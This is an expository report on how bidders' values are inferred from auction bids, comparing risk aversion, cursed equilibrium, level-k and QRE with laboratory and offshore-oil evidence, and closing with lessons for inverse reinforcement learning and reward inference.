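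The example also assumes that the analyst knows how values are distributed. Suppose she sees only that bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Risk-neutral bidders with values from 0 to 1 would bid this way, and so would square-root bidders with values from 0 to 0.75. Bidders with a joy of winning worth 0.1 would need values from −0.1 to 0.9, which puts the value behind a bid of 0.5 at 0.9 instead of 0.8. All three explanations fit the bids perfectly. The negative values might make her doubt the last one, but nothing in the bids favors risk neutrality over risk aversion. In experiments the values are known, which let Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable*, compare inferred values with the ones assigned to bidders.

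### Asking bidders about their chances

To separate beliefs from risk aversion, Armantier and Treich asked subjects how likely they were to win. Each of the eight sessions had 10 subjects and 15 rounds. In every round, subjects chose a bid for each possible value and then estimated the chance of winning with each of six bids. In each pair, the subject whose estimate was closer to the truth for a randomly chosen bid earned $4.

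Subjects greatly underestimated their chances of winning. In the first treatment, they thought a $3 bid would win 20 percent of the time and a $5 bid 45 percent, when the true figures were 47 and 74 percent. A risk-neutral bidder with these beliefs would have bid only slightly less than they did.

In the second treatment, subjects saw their true chances of winning after each round. Their estimates of those chances became nearly accurate, and then their bids fell. In the last three rounds, subjects with a value of $11 bid an average of $5.29, compared with $6.57 in the first treatment. The equilibrium bid was $5. With the feedback, 42 percent of subjects made the equilibrium bid at all six values, compared with 4 percent without it.

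The estimates of risk aversion also depend on how the analyst treats beliefs. These are the figures for the first treatment:

| What the analyst assumes about beliefs | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Subjects judge their chances correctly | 0.61 |
| Subjects share one distortion, estimated from their stated beliefs | 0.38 |
| Each subject responds to her own stated beliefs | between 0.24 and 0.27 |

Allowing risk aversion to vary from person to person lowers some estimates to just under 0.2. Armantier and Treich still reject risk neutrality in every version, and find that more risk-averse subjects tend to be more pessimistic.

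Besides correcting beliefs, a table of winning chances makes expected profits easier to calculate and might encourage people to maximize them, which could explain some of the fall in bids after the feedback. But if people overbid only because they preferred safer bets, learning the true odds should not have removed most of the overbidding.

An analyst who only wants to infer values may not need to know whether bidders are risk averse or pessimistic, unless the bidders later learn the true odds. In the uniform example, a bidder with r = 0.55 and accurate beliefs bids exactly like one with r = 0.25 who raises her chance of winning to the power 1.67. A bid of 0.5 from either bidder implies a value of 0.725. If the second bidder learns the true odds, a bid of 0.5 from her will imply a value of 0.875, while the first bidder's bids won't change because her beliefs were already accurate.

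### Risk aversion in other tasks

If risk aversion is a stable preference, it should show up outside auctions too. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, looked for it in a two-player game where each player chose between a safe option, which paid $1.60 or $2.00, and a risky one, which paid 10 cents or $3.70. They prove that in any QRE with risk-neutral players, one of the two chooses the risky option at least half the time. In the experiment, players in that role chose it only 35 percent of the time.

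The estimate of r from that game was 0.44, and two other sets of matching-pennies experiments gave 0.42 and 0.43. All three are close to the 0.52 they report for their auctions. Another team's analysis of timber auctions gave 0.56. This agreement makes risk aversion a more credible explanation than it would be if r had been fitted to only one auction.

Yet the games have the same ambiguity as the auctions, because a model with distorted probabilities fit roughly as well, again with too little weight on small probabilities. In simple lotteries, where the experimenters stated the odds and there was no opponent to misjudge, the estimate of r was only 0.31. That is closer to Armantier and Treich's estimates with stated beliefs than to the estimates from bids alone. An r of 0.5 or more in auctions may therefore combine moderate risk aversion with pessimism about winning.

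Crawford and Iriberri cite a similar result from Dorsey and Razzolini, who gave people lotteries with the same incentives a bidder faces in equilibrium. People also chose the equivalent of overbidding in the lotteries, but less than in the auctions.

### Level-k without risk aversion

Crawford and Iriberri asked whether level-k could explain Goeree and colleagues' bids without unusual preferences. They chose these data because the values are slightly uneven, so level-k and equilibrium don't predict exactly the same bids. With a separate precision λ for each subject, as in their common-value comparisons, level-k had a log-likelihood of −569.53 over 400 bids, against −624.28 for QRE. A typical bid is therefore about 15 percent more probable under level-k. They classified 65 percent of subjects as random level 1, close to the share in two of their common-value datasets.

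However, both models assumed that bidders were risk neutral and took no pleasure in winning. Goeree and colleagues' preferred model is QRE with risk aversion, so this comparison doesn't show that level-k beats it. In Armantier and Treich's first treatment, adding risk aversion to QRE improved the log-likelihood from −5,017 to −2,856 over 3,600 bids, which makes a typical bid about 1.8 times as probable. Those bids came from another experiment, and the choice rule was different, so the two improvements aren't directly comparable. But an analyst can't assume that −624.28 is the best fit QRE can achieve.

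Level-k's advantage is also surprising, because random level-1 bidders intend to make the equilibrium bid at every value except $12. The advantage seems to come mostly from how much they think errors would cost. Suppose a level-1 bidder with a value of $11 expects her rival to choose any whole-dollar bid from $0 to $11 with equal probability. She thinks that bidding $6 instead of $5 would cost her only 4 cents, and that bidding $4 would cost 12.5 cents. Against a rival who bids as in equilibrium, the true costs are 50 and 25 cents. Because she expects her rival to bid above $5 often, she sees less harm in bidding high, and the model predicts more errors in that direction.

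The level-k model with a single λ supports this interpretation. It fits better than QRE, with a log-likelihood of −644.12 against −688.44, and a mixture of types can't explain that fit because the model classifies 99 percent of subjects as random level 1. In this case level-k explains overbidding mainly as noise around the equilibrium bid, made more likely by mistaken beliefs about rivals.

Crawford and Iriberri suggest that people may learn to overbid, depending on what feedback they get about rival bids. They mention experiments by Neugebauer and Selten in which people bidding against computers initially underbid more often than they overbid.

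### A sharper test of level-k

Rasooly (*Going... going... wrong*, 2022) argues that Goeree and colleagues' auction can hardly separate level-k from equilibrium, and designs two auctions that can. Both draw values from uniform distributions, which keeps the rules simple and means that random and truthful level-0 bidders produce the same distribution of bids.

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid whether they win or lose. Suppose there are two bidders with whole-number values from 0 to 15. A level-1 bidder thinks each extra unit she bids raises her chance of winning by one sixteenth. That is worth less than one unit to her, so she bids zero whatever her value. A level-2 bidder with a value of at least 2 then bids 1, and a level-3 bidder with a value of at least 3 bids 2. In equilibrium, bids rise with the square of the value, up to about half of the highest value.

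The other is a first-price auction in which bids may be canceled at random, and a canceled bid loses. A very low bid can win if the rival's bid is canceled. Rasooly chose the cancellation probability that best separates the two theories. Level-k bids are again close to zero, while equilibrium bids are about a quarter of the bidder's value.

In both auctions, people bid far more than levels 1 to 3 predict, and equilibrium predicted their bids substantially more accurately. To fit the bids with level-k, Rasooly had to assume that people typically reasoned 30 to 35 steps ahead, which is hard to believe. Subjects also played the 11–20 game, in which each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Level-k usually describes behavior in that game well, but a subject's level there was almost unrelated to her estimated level in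 the auctions. When asked to explain their bids, very few subjects mentioned what other bidders might be thinking.

The design puts level-k at a disadvantage because level-k predicts bids so close to zero that almost any error, or any enjoyment of winning, would push bids above the prediction. That could explain some of the gap between predicted and actual bids, but not the lack of a relationship between people's levels in the two tasks, or how they explained their bids. Rasooly also allowed for risk aversion, mixtures of levels and other versions of level 0, and reached the same conclusion.

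Rasooly's conclusion that level-k can't explain behavior in auctions is too broad, because both designs use private values and so don't test whether bidders understand what winning implies about a common value. But the results do weaken Crawford and Iriberri's case that one model of beliefs explains overbidding with both private and common values. Overbidding with private values is better evidence for risk aversion and pessimism about winning than for level-k reasoning.

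## Can any model recover known values, and what data tell the models apart?

Equilibrium with moderate risk aversion can recover known values fairly well from laboratory bids in private-value auctions, while QRE recovers them badly. This test can't show which model explains the winner's curse, because cursed equilibrium and level-k predict the same bids as ordinary equilibrium in the auctions it used. To tell the models apart with common values, an analyst needs information beyond the bids, such as changes in the number of bidders or records of what the objects turned out to be worth.

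### Recovering values that experimenters assigned

Bajari and Hortacsu estimated bidders' values from their bids in an experiment by Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin, without using the values the experimenters had assigned, and then compared the two. Eighteen MBA students, in three groups of six, bid in first-price auctions with private values drawn uniformly between $0 and $30. In each round, each student entered one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six, before a coin toss decided which size was used. The experimenters then posted the bids and values on a blackboard.

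Risk-neutral equilibrium bids are two thirds of the value with three bidders and five sixths with six. The students missed these amounts by an average of $2.55 with three bidders and $0.94 with six, mostly by bidding too high.

The standard way to infer a value starts from the bidder's own problem. If G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is their density, a bid of b beats N − 1 rivals with probability G(b)^(N − 1). The expected profit (v − b)G(b)^(N − 1) is largest when

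v = b + G(b)/((N − 1)g(b)).

An analyst can estimate every term on the right-hand side from the bids. Bajari and Hortacsu compared this method with four others. The first estimates a separate bid distribution for each student. The second also assumes risk aversion, which multiplies the amount added to the bid by 1 − r. The third is a learning model that calculates G from only the bids that students had already seen. The fourth is logit QRE, with λ and the lowest and highest values estimated together.

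The table shows how far the estimated distribution of values was from the true one. The largest gap is the biggest difference between the estimated and true shares of values below any given dollar amount.

| Model | Three bidders: largest gap | Three bidders: average gap | Six bidders: largest gap | Six bidders: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral equilibrium | 0.18 | 0.107 | 0.05 | 0.039 |
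| Same, with separate bid distributions | 0.04 or 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.08 | 0.053 |
| Same, with r set at 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.018 |
| Learning | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.08 | 0.050 |
| QRE | 0.23 | 0.118 | 0.28 | 0.105 |

The paper gives two figures for one entry, 0.038 and 0.054. It doesn't give the largest gap for QRE, so we calculated the two QRE entries from the estimated ranges of values.

With three bidders, risk-neutral equilibrium fails to recover the students' values. The students bid about 81.5 percent of their values, but in the model they bid only two thirds, so its formula adds half of each bid back to infer the value. The inferred values are about 22 percent too high, and 18 percent of them exceed $30, the highest possible value. With six bidders, the formula adds back only a fifth of each bid, so a wrong assumption about shading causes a smaller error.

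The QRE estimate of the highest value was $38.12 with three bidders, and its estimate of the lowest value was $8.44 with six. Expected payoffs changed too little with the bid to tie bids closely to values. With six bidders, a $10 bid wins only about 1 percent of the time if rivals bid as in equilibrium, so a student with a value of $1 who bids $10 loses about 9 cents on average. At the estimated λ of 4.96, QRE predicts that she would be 63 percent as likely to bid $10 as to bid zero, yet no student bid above her value.

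Bajari and Hortacsu also tried QRE with risk aversion, the model that Goeree and colleagues prefer, and found that it fit extremely poorly. They point out that Goeree and colleagues knew the bidders' values and only had to estimate the noise and risk aversion, which is much easier.

The risk-averse model also needed information from outside the bids. When Bajari and Hortacsu tried to estimate r from the bids, their estimates were between 0.80 and 4.24 in two of the three sessions. An r above 1 makes no sense here, because it puts the bidder's value below her bid. They therefore set r at 0.5, a typical figure from earlier experiments. Even with the values known, r was not stable. The individual estimates average 0.53 for the three-bidder bids and 0.22 for the six-bidder bids, although the same students made both sets of bids in the same rounds.

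### Two verdicts on the same experiment

In the 2003 version of their paper, Bajari and Hortacsu favored the risk-neutral model with separate bid distributions because it did well without an assumption about r. They concluded that the "rational" models gave better estimates than the "behavioral" ones (learning and QRE). In the 2005 journal version, they instead singled out the risk-aversion model as able to produce reasonable estimates.

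The 2003 figures give some reason to prefer the later conclusion. If each rival's bids are spread evenly between zero and her own maximum, the ratio g/G is 1/b for every rival whose maximum is above b, however aggressively she bids. With two rivals, the formula still adds at least b/2 to the bid, so using a separate distribution for each rival shouldn't remove the overestimate.

Yet the published regressions imply that this estimator added only about a quarter to the three-bidder bids, and slightly less to the six-bidder bids. The calculation may have counted all five other students in a session as rivals, even in three-bidder auctions; five rivals would justify adding a fifth. With two rivals and r = 0.5, the formula adds a quarter of the bid, and the inferred values are only about 2 percent too high. The miscount is a conjecture from the published numbers, but it would explain why risk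 aversion looked better in 2005.

Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, repeated the exercise with a design that reveals more about risk aversion. Three students first bid separately, with values between $0 and $18.75. Two of them then became a joint bidder with the higher of their two values. The third student kept the same value but faced different competition, so a change in her value could not explain a change in her bid.

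The assumption of risk neutrality again inflated the estimated values. With more flexible risk-averse models, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated distribution from the true one. The samples were fairly small, so this is weaker evidence than a direct measure of the errors would be. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto left out QRE and learning because few empirical researchers use them.

### Why private values don't settle the common-value case

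None of these experiments tests cursedness, because it doesn't affect bids when values are private. Dyer, Kagel and Levin's data also can't distinguish level-k from equilibrium, because the two models predict the same bids when values are evenly spread. An analyst who assumed level-1 bidding would therefore overestimate the three-bidder values by 22 percent, as would one who assumed equilibrium.

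With common values, a method must also work back from the amount the formula gives to the signal and the object's worth. It could recover private values perfectly and still fail at this step.

### What bids alone leave open

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong showed in 1996 that, for a given number of potential bidders, bids alone can't distinguish common values from private values that tend to rise and fall together. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, explain that this is because a common-value bidder with signal x bids in equilibrium like a private-value bidder who values the object at v(x,x). But the two would respond differently if someone published the other bidders' signals.

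Even an analyst who knows that values are common can't tell whether a bidder had a higher signal and shaded more or had a lower signal and shaded less, as with the $100 bids in the earlier example.

Noise and risk aversion create similar problems. Bajari and Hortacsu note that an analyst who sees only one kind of auction can never reject an infinite λ, since some set of values will explain the bids without any errors. *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* reports that values and risk attitudes generally cannot be identified from bids alone. The paper identifies both by using differences between the objects for sale, assuming a specific form for the utility function and restricting how the distribution of values varies across objects.

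### Changing the number of bidders

Changing the number of bidders changes how much they should shade their bids. The table shows this effect in the second-price Kagel–Levin auction with a = $24, calculated for this report from Crawford and Iriberri's bid formulas.

| Bidder | Amount below her signal, N = 4 | Amount below her signal, N = 7 | Change in bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $6.00 | $8.57 | −$2.57 |
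| Half cursed (χ = 0.5) | $3.00 | $4.29 | −$1.29 |
| Fully cursed, or random level 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Random level 2, or truthful level 1 | $8.00 | $10.00 | −$2.00 |
| Truthful level 2 | about −$6.45 | about −$9.09 | about +$2.64 |
| Equilibrium with a $6 pleasure in winning | $0 | $2.57 | −$2.57 |

The analyst can use the last column without knowing anyone's signal, as long as she knows that signals are the same on average in both group sizes. If the average bid falls by $1.29 and everyone shares one χ, then χ is 0.5.

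The comparison also separates full cursedness from the $6 pleasure in winning, because they lead to identical bids with four bidders but different bids with seven. This works only if the pleasure is the same in both auctions, since someone who enjoys beating six rivals more than beating three could still look cursed.

Several explanations remain confounded, including full cursedness and random level 1. A level-2 bidder and a cursed bidder with a χ of 0.22 both lower their bids by $2.00. Auctions with three bidders would help separate these two, because going from three to four bidders lowers the level-2 bid by another $2.00 and the cursed bid by only $1.56. A population split evenly between equilibrium and level-1 bidders changes its average bid by the same amount as a population of half-cursed bidders, so the analyst would have to follow individual bidders from one group size to the other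 to tell them apart.

Outside the laboratory, better objects usually attract more bidders. If the objects with seven bidders are worth $2.57 more on average, equilibrium bidders will make the same average bid in both groups and so look fully cursed. In the offshore oil auctions that Hendricks and colleagues studied, the average high bid was $2.76 million on tracts with one to six potential bidders and $8.51 million on tracts with seven or more. Average net revenue was also higher on the second group, at $12.12 million versus $8.00 million.

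First-price auctions are harder to interpret because more competition can also lead bidders to shade less. Philip Haile, Han Hong and Matthew Shum proposed first using a version of the formula for v to remove this part of the shading. The remaining amount should not depend on N if values are private, but it should change with N, as v(x,x) does, if values are common and bidding is in equilibrium.

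This test would give the wrong answer if bidders in a common-value auction were fully cursed. The amount that remains would then be r(x), which doesn't depend on N, so an analyst who assumes that bidders reason correctly would conclude that they have private values. The test compares v(x,x) with a private value only if nobody is cursed.

### What the oil was worth

A record of realized values lets the analyst check what bidders should have believed. Hendricks and colleagues had such a record for 1,260 offshore tracts that the US government put up for auction between 1954 and 1970, in areas where nobody had yet drilled. They calculated each tract's value from its oil and gas production through 1991, minus drilling costs and royalties, and counted undrilled tracts as zero. In 1982 dollars, the average tract was worth $10.5 million and the average winning bid was $6.2 million, which left the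 winner about $4.3 million on average.

They first compared the tracts a firm won with the tracts on which it made the same bid. The tracts it won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million with six or fewer potential bidders and $6.13 million with more. Winning was therefore worse news when there was more competition, as the theory predicts. Most large firms allowed for this and bid less than the average value of the tracts they won. Texaco did not, and bid more than its tracts were worth even before allowing for the bad news in winning.

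Their main test calculates the value conditional on just winning in two ways. One uses only bids:

b + G(b|b)/g(b|b),

where G(m|b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is below m when the firm bids b, and g is its density. The other is the average realized value of tracts on which the firm and its strongest rival both bid about b. In equilibrium, the two should match.

On tracts with seven or more potential bidders, the amount inferred from bids was close to the realized value for most bids, though not for bids below $500,000 or above $10 million. On the less competitive tracts, the inferred amount exceeded the realized value for bids above about $1 million, so firms appear to have overestimated the value of those tracts.

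Hendricks and colleagues also tested a "myopic" model, which is full cursedness under another name. The data rejected it for both groups of tracts.

Partial cursedness is a different matter. If the data are good enough, an analyst could look for the χ that solves

b + G(b|b)/g(b|b) = (1 − χ)E[V | own bid b, highest rival bid b] + χE[V | own bid b].

A χ above zero would raise the left-hand side above the equilibrium value, and the error on the less competitive tracts is in that direction. But overoptimistic geologists would produce the same gap. The equation doesn't fit level-k bidders, because they misjudge how likely a bid is to win, while G describes how rivals actually bid.

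The test also depends on whether the researchers' values match what firms could reasonably have expected. The researchers valued production at auction-date prices, but the later rise in oil prices probably increased production. If so, the calculated values are too high and the firms look more cautious than they were. Differences between tracts that only the firms could see might also keep the two sides of the test from matching, even in equilibrium.

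Even so, realized values can show that a model is badly wrong. If Hendricks and colleagues had assumed private values, the same bids would have implied that profits averaged around $20 million per tract and that firms bid only slightly more than a ninth of their values on the less competitive tracts. Preparing a bid cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so profits that large should have attracted far more competition.

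### Opponents with a known strategy

The experiments that found persistent overbidding used computerized opponents, which remove uncertainty about how rivals bid. Such opponents can reveal more if the experimenter uses two different programs. The table, also calculated for this report, covers a second-price auction with a = $24 in which a bidder with signal x faces three computers and knows their program.

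| Bidder | Computers that bid at random | Computers that bid their full signals |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | x | x − $8 |
| Was at random level 1 before learning the program | x | x − $8 |
| Ignores what winning implies | x | x |
| Reasons correctly, with a $6 pleasure in winning | x + $6 | x |

Against computers that bid at random, any bid above x suggests that the bidder enjoys winning or misunderstands the price rule. Computers that bid their signals distinguish a bidder who was only wrong about her rivals from one who doesn't think about what winning implies. Neither program is enough by itself. The second can't distinguish a bidder who enjoys winning from one who ignores what winning implies.

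The comparison assumes that people believe the instructions and enjoy beating a computer as much as beating a person. Their bids will also still contain random errors. To account for these, an experimenter could compare how much money the same error loses against each program, since QRE predicts more errors where they cost less.

### Stated beliefs and repeated bids

Random level-1 bidders and fully cursed bidders are the hardest types to tell apart by their bids, but asking them what they believe can separate them. In the four-bidder first-price auction, a random level-1 bidder greatly underestimates her chance of winning, while a fully cursed bidder judges it correctly. The experimenter could also ask bidders what the object will be worth on average if they win. With a signal of $100 and a = $24, both types would answer $100. Someone who overbids only because she enjoys winning would answer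 about $92.80 if everyone's bids rise with their signals.

This assumes that people bid according to the beliefs they report. The second question is also risky, because it might lead people to think about the bad news for the first time. Asking it after the bidding would avoid that, but their answers might then differ from what they believed when they bid.

Repeated play helps show whether beliefs change. If people learn how rivals bid and their overbidding disappears, a fixed taste for winning can't have been the whole cause. Persistent overbidding could come from a taste for winning, cursedness or noise. The analyst must also follow the same people over time, since the worst overbidders tend to go bankrupt and leave.

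To infer a student's value with their learning model, Bajari and Hortacsu had to reconstruct which bids she had seen before each round. The model still produced the largest gap of any for three bidders, so tracking past bids didn't capture how the students formed their beliefs. In real auctions, bidders may see only the winning bid, and the analyst may not know what they saw.

### Estimating values without equilibrium

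A few researchers have fitted models of mistaken beliefs to bids from real markets. *Identification of first-price auctions with non-equilibrium beliefs* (An, 2017) shows that an analyst can identify a level-k model by treating a person's bids in several auctions as measurements, with error, of her type, if her type stays the same. Applied to US Forest Service timber auctions, the method suggests that bidders differ in their beliefs.

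Ben Gillen and others have also applied level-k to field data. Their work shows what values an analyst would infer if level-k were right. It doesn't test level-k against equilibrium, because such a test is much harder when nobody knows the bidders' values.

Inferred values can change a lot when beliefs are wrong. In a first-price auction with private values, the general formula is

v = b + P(b)/p(b),

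where P(b) is the chance of winning that the bidder believes she has, and p(b) is how quickly it rises with her bid. An analyst who assumes equilibrium uses the true chance instead.

In another example calculated for this report, two bidders have values between $0 and $100, and high values are more common, so that the chance of a value below v is (v/100)². A random level-1 bidder thinks her rival's bid is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, so she bids half her value. If both bidders do this, an analyst using the equilibrium formula infers values of 1.5 times the bids, when the true values are twice the bids. A bidder with a value of $80 bids $40, and the analyst infers a value of $60.

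Now suppose the seller switches to a second-price auction, where both bidders bid their values, and wants to set the most profitable reserve price (the lowest price she will accept). If the object is worth nothing to her, the best reserve is about $57.70. If she estimates values a quarter too low, she chooses about $43.30, and her average revenue falls by 2.6 percent.

In Bajari and Hortacsu's three-bidder auctions, the error goes the other way. The best reserve for a later second-price sale would be $15, but a seller who relied on the risk-neutral estimates would set it at about $18.30. This would reduce her revenue by only 2.3 percent, but it could matter a good deal to the bidders, because the chance that the object goes unsold would rise from 12.5 to about 23 percent.

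An analyst can also leave the cause of the errors open. Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Tsionas (2012), in *Bayesian estimation approaches to first-price auctions*, estimate private values while allowing bids to be systematically above or below the best bid. They find significant underbidding in timber auctions in British Columbia. If they are right, an analyst who treated those bids as optimal would underestimate what the timber was worth to the bidders. But without known values or other outside evidence, the analyst can't rule out that a low bid was the best bid of someone who valued the timber less.

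## What does the case teach about inferring rewards from behavior?

An analyst with the wrong model of how people choose can predict their behavior well and still be wrong about what they want. Computer scientists study this problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They have found that some errors in the model do little harm, but the errors behind the winner's curse are mostly harmful.

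### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and an algorithm learns to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function behind someone's behavior. One purpose is to find out what people want, so that engineers can build AI systems that help them get it.

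The estimate depends on a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce behavior. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common ones. The optimality model assumes that people always take the best action. The Boltzmann model assumes that someone in state s takes action a with probability proportional to

exp(βQ(s,a)),

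where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts optimally afterward. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that she wants reward but also puts some weight on acting unpredictably. A sealed bid has no "afterward", so for a single auction the Boltzmann model is the logit formula with β in place of λ.

| Inverse reinforcement learning | Auction |
|---|---|
| State the person is in | Signal |
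| Action | Bid |
| Reward | Value minus price, plus anything else the bidder cares about |
| Dynamics (what each action leads to) | How rivals' bids, and the signals behind them, decide what she wins and pays |
| Behavioral model | Equilibrium, cursed equilibrium, level-k or QRE |
| Noise level, β | Precision, λ |

Auctions are an imperfect example of inferring rewards from behavior. In a laboratory auction, the experimenter sets the money payoffs and sees the signals, so researchers can hold the reward fixed and estimate the behavioral model instead. Outside the laboratory, inference is harder than usual because the analyst can't see a bidder's signal, whereas she could see the state of a video game someone was playing. Unlike the fixed walls of a maze, a bidder's rivals also have values and beliefs of their own, so the analyst's assumptions about one bidder affect what she infers about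 the rest.

### Where the error goes

If the behavioral model is wrong, some other part of the estimate has to change to fit the data.

- The reward can change. In the four-bidder second-price auction with a = $24, an analyst who assumes correct reasoning can explain fully cursed bids by a $6 pleasure in winning that the bidders don't feel.
- The noise level can change. The Caltech students look much more careful under level-k than under QRE.
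- The beliefs can change. Level-k explains bids above the signal by a belief that rivals bid timidly, although Crawford and Iriberri suspect that those bidders misunderstood the price rule.

If a model attributes overbidding to a pleasure in winning that the bidder doesn't feel, the error matters most to anyone who wants to help her. An AI agent that used this model to bid for her would keep overpaying to give her that pleasure, when she would rather have the money.

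### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behavior into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns rewards into actions. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Consider someone who bids her full signal in a common-value auction:

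- She may want money and overlook what winning implies.
- She may want nothing at all and bid her signal out of habit.
- She may want only to bid her signal, and do so perfectly.
- She may want to lose money, but always choose as if she wanted the opposite.

The bids can't separate these explanations, even if the analyst knows exactly what she would bid in every situation.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behavior, and the "habit" explanation contains little else. If the shortest way to describe her bids is "what a cursed profit-seeker would do", the habit program can include that description and add a few instructions, so it will always be close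 to the shortest possible. The explanation that she wants to lose money is almost as simple as the explanation that she wants to make it, since the two programs differ only by two minus signs.

Their proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived language can make any explanation short. They also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would accept is much longer than the simplest ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate, people disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating bias from rationality. The problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

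An assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner also can't rule out doing badly. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", beliefs about rewards or rationality that they can't get from behavior alone. Auction experimenters already make some, assuming that people prefer more money to less and that λ in the logit formula isn't negative. Bids alone can't justify these assumptions, because reversing the signs of λ and every payoff leaves the predicted bids unchanged. Few people would object to either assumption, which makes the theorem less alarming for auctions, but neither helps to decide whether an overbidder is cursed or enjoys winning.

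### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate ask, more narrowly, when an analyst with unlimited data will still infer a good enough reward function if her assumed model of the behavior is wrong. They use two standards for "good enough." The weaker is that the inferred reward implies the same best behavior as the true one, and the stricter is that it ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order.

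| Assumed model | Gets the best behavior right if | Gets the whole ranking right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the model has no error, and people use every action that is equally good | never |
| Boltzmann | people sometimes take every action, and take the best ones most often | the only error is in β |
| Maximal causal entropy | a condition holds that has no simple description | the only error is in the weight on unpredictability |

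So a model with noise tolerates more errors than one without. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann model can be wrong about the pattern of a person's mistakes and still learn which option is best for that person, provided that the person chooses it most often. A cursed bidder doesn't meet this condition. In the four-bidder auction, a fully cursed bidder with a signal of $100 most often bids $100, but she would do better to bid several dollars less.

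Errors about the dynamics are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that with almost any natural behavioral model, a mistake about what actions lead to, or about how much people discount the future, can lead an analyst to infer a reward function whose optimal behavior is wrong. Cursed and level-k bidders misjudge what a winning bid leads to, so an analyst who assumes they judge it correctly attributes the wrong dynamics to them. The proof requires an exact match, though, and Skalse and Abate expect a small error about the dynamics to make only a small difference.

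Even with the right behavioral model, an analyst can infer a reward function that is wrong in a new environment. Suppose a certain bid wins half the time. If the bidder's reward were $1 higher than the analyst thinks when that bid wins and $1 lower when it loses, the bid's average reward would be the same, and so would her behavior. But if more competition cuts the chance of winning to a quarter, the bid's average reward is 50 cents lower than the analyst thinks, and the analyst may be wrong about which bid is best for her. Auction researchers avoid this particular ambiguity by assuming that a losing bidder gets zero.

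### How large the errors get

No behavioral model is exactly right, so the size of the error matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging result and one encouraging one. It measures the gap between the assumed model and real behavior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference in the log-probability that the two assign to what the person does.

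When actions are continuous, a model of a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the truth for every state and every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of its largest possible value. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know whether she likes high or low numbers. If she likes very low numbers, she also wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. She therefore picks 1, and the analyst wrongly infers that she likes high numbers. The assumed model is still almost perfect on average because this quirk affects so few numbers.

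This requires a bias located exactly where the data happen to be. Hong and colleagues find a better result if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameter, with curvature of at least c. This usually means that an action which becomes less attractive as the parameter rises doesn't become attractive again later. The expected squared error is then at most

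(2/c) × average divergence.

In the four-bidder auction, this bound can't be any tighter. Suppose bids are normally distributed around the amount the bidder intends, with standard deviation σ. Fully cursed bidders intend to bid their signals, but the analyst thinks they intend to bid $6 less. With the signal as the unknown parameter, c is 1/σ², the divergence is 18/σ², and the bound on the squared error is 36. The analyst's estimates of the signals are exactly $6 too high, so the squared error is also 36.

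The divergence depends on the noise σ, although the bound does not. If σ is $3, the divergence is 2, and the analyst will soon notice that her model fits badly. If σ is $12, the divergence is 0.125, so a typical bid is only 13 percent more probable under the true model. Crawford and Iriberri's models differed by 9 to 26 percent in likelihood per bid. When bidders are noisy, a difference in fit of that size can accompany a $6 error in the inferred signal.

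Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents crossed small grids toward a distant goal worth 3 or stopped at a nearer point worth 1. The agents had a 30 percent chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some underestimated this risk and others cared too little about the future, but the analyst's model allowed for neither bias. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without sudden jumps, as the agents' behavior diverged further from the model.

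They found the same with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play toward the imitation. As they did, their estimates of where the players were trying to land improved. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the last step used the right model by construction and there was only one number to infer. The theory also assumes that only one reward function fits best, which leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

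Assuming the wrong model of a person can hurt reward inference more than the person's irrationality does. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases. Inference got much worse when the analyst assumed Boltzmann rationality, but the type of bias mattered much less when the analyst knew it. For example, a shortsighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one farther away. An analyst who thinks she sees both concludes that she values the near one about as much as the far one. An analyst who thinks that a cursed bidder sees the bad news in winning makes the same mistake.

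### Inferring payoffs from games

Inverse game theory infers payoffs from the behavior of several people who affect each other. Recent work often assumes that they play a QRE. This avoids some of the ambiguity of exact equilibrium, but again only the product of λ and payoff affects behavior. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows how to estimate both λ and the payoffs in two-player zero-sum games.

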